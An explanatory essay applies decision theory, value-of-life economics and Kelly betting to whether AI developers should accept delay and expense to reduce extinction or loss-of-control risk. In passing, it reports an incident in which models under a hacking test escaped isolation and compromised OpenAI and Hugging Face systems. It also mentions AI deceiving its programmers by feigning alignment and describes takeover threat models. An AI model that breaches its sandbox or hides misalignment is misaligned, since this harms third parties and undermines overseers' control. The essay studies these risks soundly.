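# Weighing an unrecoverable failure against delay and expense when building an AI

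## What kinds of failure does a developer face when trying to build an AI?

Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match skilled people across most intellectual work. They spend part of their time and money on safety work, such as testing models before release and monitoring their behavior. How much of this work is sensible depends on what can go wrong without it. Most engineering failures waste money and time, and people learn from them. Some researchers think that a sufficiently powerful AI could also cause human extinction or take control from humans, and that neither could be undone. Weighing the chance of such an outcome against the delay and expense of safety work is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

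### From a wasted budget to an unrecoverable outcome

The mildest failure is a system that does not work. The developer has spent the budget and perhaps a year or two, and has nothing to sell. Investors lose money and a rival may build a working system first, but the staff can use what they learned in another attempt.

A system may also work, but badly enough to do damage. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. The power fails, but engineers can replace the line.

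In a case that came to light in 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned down for the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models got past the controls isolating them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The consequence so far appears to be higher expense. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

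An *ordinary project loss* is a failure that wastes money or time, or damages a reputation, but leaves the developer or someone else able to try again. It includes both useless systems and repairable accidents. Such a loss can still be terrible, since people may die even though the developer can try again. Shah and colleagues, for example, place the crash of a self-driving car well below the harms that concern them, because human drivers have fatal crashes all the time.

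Whether a failure is recoverable depends on who would have to recover. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. His examples for a single person were a stolen car, which the owner can replace, and a fatal car crash. A larger group could recover from a recession but not from a genocide. For humanity as a whole, he classed the thinning of the ozone layer as recoverable and contrasted it with what he called an existential risk, where a bad result would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

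An *unrecoverable outcome* is a result after which no one can repair the damage or try again. For AI, the two standard examples are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control. A disaster can be very large and still be recoverable, as Bostrom judged a world war fought with conventional weapons to be, though he called it extremely horrible. An unrecoverable outcome also doesn't have to kill everyone, since he included futures in which people live on but can never again develop as they might have. In one of his examples, someone tells a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

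The boundary of this category is unclear. Greaves (2023) surveys possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. One open choice is whether to define the catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* kept extinction in the definition but changed the rest to the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", which requires a judgement about what is desirable. Extinction clearly qualifies, but after a loss of control, people at the time could not observe whether the loss was permanent. They could only estimate how likely a later generation was to regain control, so they could not be certain that the event met the definition.

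Developers already use the distinction when they decide how to work. For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend a strategy they call "observe and mitigate", in which developers release the technology in stages, watch for problems, and then adopt stricter measures against the ones that appear. They worry that precautions taken too early can backfire, and cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But they reject this strategy for "severe" harms, which they define as those large enough to significantly harm humanity. In the case of extinction, as Bostrom noted, nobody can learn from the error. Shah and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent, because its scientists had to use calculations to rule out, before the first test, the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Their category of severe harms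 is broader than unrecoverable ones, and they leave the exact threshold to society.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets five criteria for the dangerous abilities that OpenAI tracks, one of which is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". Because of the "or", this criterion also covers harms that people could repair but would have no time to prevent.

### Probability, utility and expected value

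To compare a likely small loss with an unlikely enormous one, a developer needs a number for how probable each possible outcome is and another for how good or bad it is.

Decision theorists often treat a probability, a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), as a degree of belief. For AI catastrophe there is little alternative, because there is no record of past cases to count. Bostrom argues that a decision has to rest on what the decider knows. Physicists now know that the first atomic bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, but he still considers it to have been a risk because the people who had to decide did not yet know that.

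*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of 10,000 ducats. The example goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells it to show why money is a poor measure of value. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for that ticket. A pauper would be foolish to, because losing 9,000 ducats would hurt him far more than the extra winnings would help. Decision theorists therefore put *utility* in place of money: a number for how good an outcome is, which need not rise in proportion to money or years of life. Expected utility is the same sum with utilities in it:

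EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given act A) × U(outcome)

The encyclopedia's example is a long walk on a day with a 60% chance of rain. Suppose getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry with an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, taking the umbrella guarantees 4, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

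The walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both versions. The advice reversed only because the distances between them changed. Similarly, nearly everyone agrees that human extinction is worse than a late launch, and that a late launch is worse than a safe one on time. But a developer can't decide from this ranking alone whether to wait. The developer also needs some idea of how much worse extinction is and how much waiting would lower its probability.

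Some philosophers do not accept expected utility as the right guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, describes expected utility as the prevailing view and lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded values, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

### How one developer came to the question

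Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 to build a superintelligence. In a series of blog posts in September 2008, he described how he had handled the danger in his own plans and where he had gone wrong.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that from 1996 to 2000 he wanted any superintelligence as fast as possible, by any method that looked like it might work, and preferably by all of them at once. He saw no danger in speed because he believed that a superintelligence would work out what was right and then do it. If that were true, a developer could fail only by being slow or by building something that did not run.

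In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky writes about a doubt that occurred to him in 2000. If life turned out to be meaningless, there would be no right thing for the machine to discover, and some people might still prefer that it not kill them. They presumably included Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky thought life was unlikely to be meaningless, and he considered the possibility mostly because it left a small gap in an argument he had thought was airtight.

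By 2001 he had a contingency plan, which he named Friendly AI, to work out how to write a morality into the machine in case it did not find one by itself. He gave up an earlier idea for an open-source crash programme but otherwise kept his pace, and the institute would start coding as soon as it had the money. He later blamed how gradually his view had changed. He could concede a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, and no single step was big enough to make him reconsider the plan. Anyone who decides by expected value should recognise the mistake, because a probability of disaster that rises from nothing to 20% ought to change the decision at some point, and his schedule stayed the same.

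In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that he finally stopped when he began to see intelligence more mechanically, as a process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes and can steer toward worthless ones as well as good ones. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out the human species for no purpose and converted everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He dates this realisation to late 2002, but warns that he no longer trusts his memory for the order of events.

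Nobody was in danger at the time, because Yudkowsky had no code ready to run and, he says, his design was only partly coherent. He took no comfort in that, because he had fully intended to write the code and run it. He also refused to say that he had almost destroyed the world, because he thought the claim would flatter him. His story shows in some detail how a person can acknowledge a risk and still plan as if it were zero, but it is one man's recollection and not evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

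In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that he had claimed to take the risk of a fundamental mistake into account and had constructed careful arguments for tolerating it, though such a mistake would have killed him and everyone else. He compares his old self to a teenager who skips the seat belt, who would admit that a crash can kill but does not feel that it is allowed to happen.

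Yudkowsky suspected that other AGI researchers were in the same position. They can picture the headline about a rival who got there first, and those who have started companies know that they can run out of venture capital. He thought that making a mistake that kills six billion people (roughly the world's population when he was writing) is less real to them. He admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, and he had no survey or experiment, so this is a conjecture from his own case. If he was right, though, developers' estimates will predictably give ordinary losses full weight and the unrecoverable one almost none. He wrote that stopping also hurt a researcher's reputation, because anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" immediately lost standing among AGI researchers of the time.

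In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky concluded that only one policy could have saved him in his earlier ignorance: staying where he stood until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". There are many clever arguments for stepping on ground that may hold a landmine, but they seem weaker once a mine has exploded.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the 2025 Google DeepMind paper, replied under Yudkowsky's post that solving safety would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He concluded that a group that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to be the first to build one. He also thought that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things.

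Another reader, Alex_U, questioned the rule itself, asking whether the same reasoning would have held back every technology, including the water wheel, until someone had proved it completely safe, which nobody could ever do. Read literally, the rule does put no limit on how much delay and expense a developer should accept for certainty. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment that Yudkowsky praised, gave it a looser reading. He argued that if doom were 99.9% likely anyway, people should go ahead with a plan that they knew had a 1% chance of success. He objected to going ahead on a feeling that the plan might work, without understanding why it should.

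OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a similar but milder rule. It would require structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal and does not claim to have them yet. Even a good safety case would leave some risk, and somebody would still have to decide whether to spend another month reducing it.

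A commenter called Yvain came closest to putting this as a calculation. He asked how much safety research a developer with careless competitors must do before going full speed has a better expected result than continuing the research. A developer with no competitors would still face most of the same problem, because more research costs money and delays whatever good the AI would do. It would have to decide how much delay and expense a given reduction in the chance of an unrecoverable outcome is worth.

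## When is a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe worth a delay?

Suppose that a developer has a system ready to launch and believes that more safety work would make an unrecoverable outcome less likely. If it launches now, the probability of that outcome is p₀. If it launches later, the probability falls to p₁, but the delay has a cost, C. Call the value that the outcome would destroy L. The expected loss is p₀ × L from launching now and p₁ × L + C from launching later, so delay has the better expected value when

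(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

A delay is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause (L), exceeds the cost of delay. The *cost of delay* is everything lost by launching later: the extra budget, the benefits postponed and the harms that continue in the meantime. Dividing it by L gives the *break-even risk reduction*, the fall in probability at which the expected loss avoided equals the cost of delay.

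### A lab that could wait a year

Suppose a lab can either launch an AI today with a 2% chance of killing everyone, or spend another year and $10 billion to cut that chance to 1%. To compare these options, the lab needs to put a dollar value on 8.2 billion lives. A value of $100,000 per life is deliberately low, since the US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, but the total still comes to $820 trillion.

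One percentage point of that is $8.2 trillion, or 820 times the budget. If the budget were the only cost, the delay would break even if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 82,000. The $10 billion would then be well spent even if the lab had badly overestimated what its year of work would achieve.

Besides adding to the lab's budget, a delay postpones the AI's benefits to everyone else. If those postponed benefits are worth $1 trillion, about 3% of what the US economy produces in a year, the break-even reduction rises to about 0.12%, or roughly 1 in 800. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1% would still easily justify the delay, but cutting it from 2% to 1.9% would not, because a tenth of a percentage point is worth only $820 billion.

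So most of the cost is the postponed benefits, and the budget is only about 1% of the total. To cancel out the full percentage-point reduction in risk, the postponed benefits would have to reach about $8.2 trillion, or a quarter of a year's US output. Someone who expects a great deal from AI might believe they would, particularly if the AI could prevent some of the deaths during the year.

The answer is less sensitive to the $820 trillion figure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) averages two estimates of the economic loss from human extinction, $600 trillion from the American judge Richard Posner and $487 trillion based on the world's total wealth. Using the average, $543.5 trillion, raises the lab's break-even reduction from 0.12% to 0.19%.

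### What the delay buys

The inequality contains the fall in risk and not its level. Suppose one lab faces a 20% risk that a year's work would lower to 19.95%, and another faces a 1% risk that a year's work would lower to 0.8%. At the prices above, the first lab's year is worth $410 billion and the second's is worth $1.64 trillion. Only the second lab should wait, although its system is far safer. (Whether anyone should launch at 20% at all is a different question, and depends on what the AI has to offer.)

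A lab can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose a first year of work cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, a second from 1% to 0.7%, and a third from 0.7% to 0.6%. If each year costs $1.01 trillion, the first two years are worth the cost but the third is not, so the lab should launch at 0.7%. Yudkowsky's rule of standing still until the ground is safe had no such stopping point, as Alex_U complained.

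A high level of risk can still matter indirectly, because there may be more risk to remove. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power between paying customers, safety research and research on more capable models. In one scenario, the lab moves computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on. Customers lose services worth about two months of the 18-month period, and the more capable models arrive on schedule. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, a drop of 24 percentage points. If the chance starts at 25%, a similar sacrifice lowers it to 14%, a drop of 11 points. The scenario is built from people's risk judgements, and Gan does not offer its results as estimates of the real danger.

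Slowing down does not always reduce risk in this model. Gan assumes that a capable AI in use has new opportunities to do harm every month, and that each step up in capability carries its own danger however slowly the lab takes it. Slower research therefore adds months of exposure, and it lowers the total risk only if safety knowledge grows enough in the extra time. A lab that spends its year of delay running the same AI internally, without learning much about how to control it, might leave the risk unchanged or even increase it.

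### The price of a life

The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million is a *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which is the money people give up to avoid small risks of death, scaled to one expected death. It is not the price of a particular person's life. If 10,000 people each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they pay $14.2 million in total and prevent one death on average.

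Economists can ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or watch what people do. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, mention purchases of bike helmets and smoke alarms, and the extra wages for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The results vary a lot. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, put the usual range at 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime income, but they also cite a study in which American soldiers' decisions to re-enlist implied only $3 million to $4 million.

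All of this evidence concerns small risks, because small risks are what people actually trade for money. Someone who pays $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk usually can't find $14.2 million to avoid certain death. The formal definition reflects this. Martin and Pindyck define the VSL as the rate at which a person would exchange a little wealth for a little more chance of survival:

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)]

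Here w is the person's wealth and p is the chance of death they already face. The utility of that wealth is u(w) if they live and v(w) if they die, and u′ and v′ are the utilities of one extra dollar in each case. The numerator is what the person loses by dying, and the denominator is what an extra dollar is worth to them on average. When p is high, people have less reason to hold on to their money because they will probably not live to enjoy it, so the VSL goes up. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. Because of it, a VSL measured on people in ordinary jobs may not apply to people who face a large risk of extinction.

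Shulman and Thornley apply the ordinary figure to a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they estimate would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people. For 330 million Americans, that means at least 181,500 fewer expected deaths, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They then suppose the government pays everything up front and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting foreigners or future generations.

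By the same arithmetic, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. That leaves some room for error, but the 0.1-point figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. A reader who doubts that governments know how to make AI safer could reasonably choose a lower number for the AI part of the programme, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost.

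Governments don't always want this kind of calculation, either. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency is ending its longstanding practice of calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits.

### Can the price of one life be multiplied by everyone?

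The lab's calculation reaches $820 trillion by assuming that extinction is as bad as 8.2 billion separate deaths, each valued as if it were the only one. Martin and Pindyck give two reasons to be careful. The VSL does not measure what people would pay to avoid a large probability of death, which they expect to be much more. It also may not give a sensible total when added up across a country. At $14.2 million each, 340 million Americans are worth about $4,800 trillion, or some 155 years of US output, which no country could pay. Even one percentage point of risk comes to $142,000 per American, well over a year's output per person.

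At the opposite end of the scale, Posner conjectured that as risks shrink, people's willingness to pay falls faster than the probability does, until they might accept a minuscule risk for nothing. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the danger of particle colliders, rejects valuing a life less when the risk is small, arguing that a life is worth the same however likely its loss is. Both could be right, since Posner's conjecture is about how people behave and the article's objection is about what a life is worth. The lab's 1% is in any case a hundred times larger than the risks in a typical VSL study.

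In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones's work, the economist Judith Chevalier uses asteroid defence as evidence of what a society pays to avoid extinction. She roughly estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to lower the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark she compares it with. Public indifference does not seem to explain the low spending, since only 9% of adults in a 2023 survey she cites thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find low probabilities hard to judge.

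Her figure is still more than seven times the lab's $100,000, although Americans are richer than most people and would pay more. Because the lab chose a low price, much of this dispute doesn't affect its conclusion. A low price doesn't help with outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, because a VSL prices only deaths. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals and how to treat catastrophes that do not end in death.

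Instead of using the VSL, one can ask how much of their income people would give up to eliminate the risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 70% of each year's consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In exchange, the planner gets a guaranteed and indefinitely prosperous future, so the figure depends heavily on how good that future would be.

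### Jones on how much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that people will develop AI and asks what share of a country's GDP should be spent on making it safer.

Jones starts from Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so similar spending might make sense. Jones does not rely on this comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. His second argument uses a value of a statistical life of $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000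 the economy produces per person in a year. If the danger arrives within 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year, provided the spending works.

The model makes that last condition explicit. A representative person divides income between consumption, c, and safety, x. Extinction happens or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years, with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If it doesn't happen, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of life, with value V, which a factor β discounts because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximise

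u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Spending on safety is optimal when the last dollar does as much good as it would have done as consumption. Lashkari rewrites this condition as −δ′(x) = 1/VSL. With a VSL of $10 million, each person should keep paying until one more dollar lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 million. As with the lab, the best amount to spend depends on how much more spending would lower the risk, not on the level of risk itself.

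In his main case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending, that money could remove at most half of it, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. Spending everything the country produces in a year would thus lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Future generations count for nothing. The best policy in the model is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

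| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
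| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The best share of GDP to spend can fall when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove four-fifths of the removable risk, the best share is lower than in the main case, because less money is needed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the assumptions drawn at random, including a starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of runs. It was zero in the 33% of runs where the risk was very small or money could do little to reduce it. With starting risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

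These percentages look too high for Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, he values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. By the basic inequality, the country would be paying about four times what the reduction is worth. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units: the model values life in years of consumption but counts ten years of safety spending as one. Jones's introductory calculation avoids this by spreading the $100,000 over the years. If the model counted all ten years, the best spending in the main case would be zero. The best spending would be above zero again if the starting risk were 5%, which is at the low end of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. The table is therefore more useful for seeing which assumptions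 matter than for deciding how much to spend.

Jones also makes a much more modest proposal in slides from August 2025, calling it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, that spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 34,000. At the main case's rate of progress, $100 billion would buy less than half that reduction. That rate is a guess, though, and a pessimistic one if the first safety projects are the most productive. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not name the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

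It's also unclear what the money would buy. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, and Jones's slides list slowing down among the possible strategies. In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only currently known method is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically. He thinks this isn't happening because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, a safety budget is only a small part of the cost, as it was for the lab with its $10 billion. Jones's model takes income as given, so it leaves out the growth that a slowdown would postpone.

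## Why is a failure that rules out another attempt different from an ordinary loss?

An unrecoverable failure does damage, as an ordinary project loss does, but it also removes everyone's chance to try again. The comparison between the cost of delay and L treats a catastrophe as one large loss, but the lost attempts have a value of their own, which is easy to leave out or count twice.

### What another attempt is worth

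Suppose that each attempt to build some AI costs c, succeeds with probability s, and earns a prize B if it succeeds. After a failure, the developer can try again on the same terms. Call the value of the whole project V. Then

V = sB − c + (1 − s)V

because with probability 1 − s the developer has paid for an attempt and still has the project. Solving for V gives

V = (sB − c) / s

Suppose each attempt costs $1 billion (c) and has a 20% chance (s) of achieving a success worth $10 billion (B). A single attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = $1 billion on average. If the developer can keep trying until it succeeds, the project is worth $5 billion on average, because it will take an average of five attempts, costing $5 billion in total, to win the $10 billion.

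The *continuation value* is the value of everything people can still do after an attempt, including trying again. Here it is $5 billion after every failure, so a project that fails four times out of five can still be a good investment.

Now add a probability q that an attempt ends the project for good and does damage L. The value becomes

V = (sB − c − qL) / (s + q)

Suppose q is 0.05 and the ending does no damage (L = 0), perhaps because the developer just loses its licence. V still falls from $5 billion to $4 billion, only because the developer might lose its remaining attempts. If L is $100 billion, V falls to −$16 billion for a developer that keeps trying until the end, so the sensible choice is never to start.

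An unrecoverable failure therefore costs L + V, the damage plus the continuation value. If there is no damage, the developer should pay up to an extra $0.2 billion per attempt, 5% of the $4 billion it could otherwise lose, for a method that removes the danger.

The prospect of losing later attempts never changes whether the first is worth making, though. V is positive exactly when sB − c − qL, the value of trying once, is positive. If the first attempt isn't worth making, neither are the later ones, so losing them doesn't matter. Continuation value matters when the developer chooses between a cheap, risky attempt and a safer, more expensive one.

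### How risk adds up over repeated launches

Because the developer expects to make several attempts, the total risk of ruin is higher than the 5% that may seem tolerable for one. If each attempt has probability s of success and q of ruin, the chance that ruin comes before success is q / (s + q), which is 20% when s is 0.2 and q is 0.05. If s were only 0.1, it would be 33%, because the developer would need more attempts, each with the same 5% risk.

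AI companies keep launching new models after a successful launch. If every launch carries an independent 2% risk of an unrecoverable outcome, the chance of getting through n launches safely is 0.98ⁿ. The total risk is about 18% over ten launches and about 51% over 35.

The total risk depends on both assumptions. If the risk starts at 2% but halves with each launch, the total never reaches 4%, however many launches follow. The risks may also not be independent. Suppose the 2% is a developer's estimate of the chance that its safety method doesn't work at all, and that such a method would fail at the first launch. Surviving that launch would then show that the method works, so ten launches would be no riskier than one. To estimate the total risk, a developer needs to know how many launches will follow this one and whether experience is making them safer.

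### What a failure teaches

The retry formula assumes that developers learn nothing from failure, so the tenth attempt has the same chance of success as the first. In practice, engineers usually find out what broke. Suppose there is no danger of ruin and the first failure raises s from 0.2 to 0.4 for all later attempts. After that failure, the project is worth (0.4 × 10 − 1) / 0.4 = $7.5 billion. Its value at the start is 1 + 0.8 × 7.5 = $7 billion, up from $5 billion without learning.

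Being able to learn from a failed attempt makes an unrecoverable failure worse by comparison. If the first attempt ruled out any others, the developer would lose a continuation value of $7.5 billion, rather than the $5 billion it would lose if it couldn't learn.

Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the failure. After a permanent loss of control, some people might understand what had gone wrong, but they could not use the knowledge to build a better AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Yudkowsky imagines that people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything. With unlimited retries, he thinks, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas for making AI safe succeed.

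Ten safe launches give a developer very little evidence about whether the risk of catastrophe is zero or just small. If each launch carries a 2% risk, there is still an 82% chance that all ten go by without disaster, compared with 100% if there is no risk. By contrast, a developer whose attempts usually fail in the ordinary way will find that out within a few tries.

### Betting everything on a good bet

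The blogger Scott Alexander makes a different argument about ruin in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023). He was responding to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had pointed out that the activists who fought nuclear power were sure they were saving the world but instead left it dependent on fossil fuels. Alexander agrees about nuclear power and thinks excessive caution has done similar damage in medical research and housing. He uses the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers, to explain why AI might be different.

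Suppose a gambler can bet any amount on one coin flip a day, double or nothing, and guesses right 75% of the time. Each dollar bet returns $1.50 on average. A gambler who starts with $1,000 and bets everything each day will have about $7,600 on average after five days, but a 76% chance of having nothing. After 50 days the average is about $640 billion, which comes entirely from a roughly 1 in 1.8 million chance of winning every bet and owning more money than exists in the world.

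Kelly's rule is to bet the fraction of one's money, f, that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For this coin, that means maximising

0.75 × ln(1 + f) + 0.25 × ln(1 − f)

The gambler should bet half of their money each day (f = 0.5). A typical gambler who does this will turn $1,000 into roughly $700,000 in 50 days, and can never lose everything.

Alexander thinks science and technology are very good bets, but he concludes that people should not bet everything at once, even on a very good bet. Leaded gasoline and thalidomide turned out badly, but society mostly recovered, and it's much better off than if nobody had tried to invent fuels and medicines. A technology that could destroy the world puts everything at stake. If people try ten things like nuclear power, each with a 50-50 chance of going well, a handful may die in accidents while everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If they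 try ten things like AI at the same odds, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten go well and bring unimaginable abundance, and a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that at least one goes badly and kills everyone.

The ten gambles are another case of risk adding up over repeated launches, with a 50% risk each time instead of 2%, and they don't depend on Kelly's rule. At 2% per gamble, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving all ten, so the strength of the argument depends on the odds assumed for each gamble.

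Kelly's rule also doesn't show that betting everything is a mistake. It suits someone who cares about the long-run growth rate of their money, or whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. A gambler with linear utility, who values the millionth dollar as much as the first, should bet everything every time. With n flips left, always betting everything turns a dollar into 1.5ⁿ dollars on average, even after counting gamblers who go broke and miss the remaining flips as having zero. Most people would still refuse to bet this way, which suggests that their utility isn't linear. How quickly extra dollars lose value to them as they get richer affects how much risk the benefits of AI could justify.

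The casino also differs from AI in that a gambler can choose how much to bet. A gambler following Kelly's rule never bets everything if there is any chance of losing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the only options are to bet everything or nothing, he always bets nothing, whether the chance of losing is 50% or one in a billion. Alexander doesn't accept that. He allows that the first vaccination had some minuscule chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone, and he finds the idea of a world that never tries to build AI "pretty depressing". So he must be weighing the size of the risk against the benefits, which can't be done with Kelly's rule when the bet is all or nothing.

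His argument still supports making smaller bets where possible. Repeated gambles with a limited loss are much safer than one that stakes everything, and they let the gambler adjust between them. Whether AI developers can arrange their work this way depends on how much they can learn from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.

### Counting the lost future once

A correct expected-value calculation doesn't need an extra penalty for irreversibility. In the earlier example, the developer that risks losing its licence has a project worth $4 billion. If it sets L at $4 billion because losing the licence would forfeit the project, the formula gives (2 − 1 − 0.2) / 0.25 = $3.2 billion. This is too low, because dividing by s + q already accounts for the lost attempts.

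The lab in the last section could make the same mistake with the $820 trillion it put on 8.2 billion lives. The value of a statistical life is based on what people give up to keep the rest of their lives, so it already covers whatever they expect to do in those years. If the lab doubled the figure because death is permanent, it would count the same years twice.

That figure leaves out people who have not been born, and probably most of what a safe AI would add to the lives of people today. If those benefits came to $1 trillion a year for 30 years, extinction would destroy another $30 trillion, which would raise L by less than 4%. So for extinction, the lost chance to build a safe AI adds little to the value of the lives lost.

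If people permanently lose control but nobody dies, a calculation based on the value of a statistical life puts the loss at zero. Nearly all of the loss is continuation value, which is everything people would have chosen to do if they had stayed in charge, so a calculation that counts only immediate damage would miss almost all of it.

Irreversibility therefore affects what a developer should include in L, and the developer should count it only once. It also affects timing, since waiting for information can be worthwhile before an irreversible step.

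### The first critical try

The retry formula takes q as given, but people disagree widely about how large q is for AI and how much developers can reduce it by practising on weaker systems. The dispute is mostly about *alignment*, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He accepts that weaker systems can provide "all sorts of information", but doubts whether solutions that work on them will carry over, since some problems may appear only when an AI becomes dangerous. For example, an AI might deceive its programmers by appearing more aligned than it is. If this problem appears at about the median time for such problems, around half of them will appear later.

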